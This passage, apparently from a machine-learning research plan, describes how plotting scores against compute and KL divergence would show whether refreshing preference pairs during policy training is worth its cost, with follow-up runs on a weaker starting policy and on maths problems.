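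Plotting the scores against compute and against KL divergence would show what kind of advantage refreshing has. If the refreshed policies lead on both plots, refreshing improves the policy enough to justify the extra compute. If they lead only at equal KL divergence, a developer with a fixed compute budget might do better to use it on a larger set of pairs sampled once. If they lead only at equal compute, their advantage may come from moving further from the starting model, and an offline run with a lower beta might match them. Repeating the experiment with a weaker starting policy and on maths problems would test whether the results depend on the model or the task.
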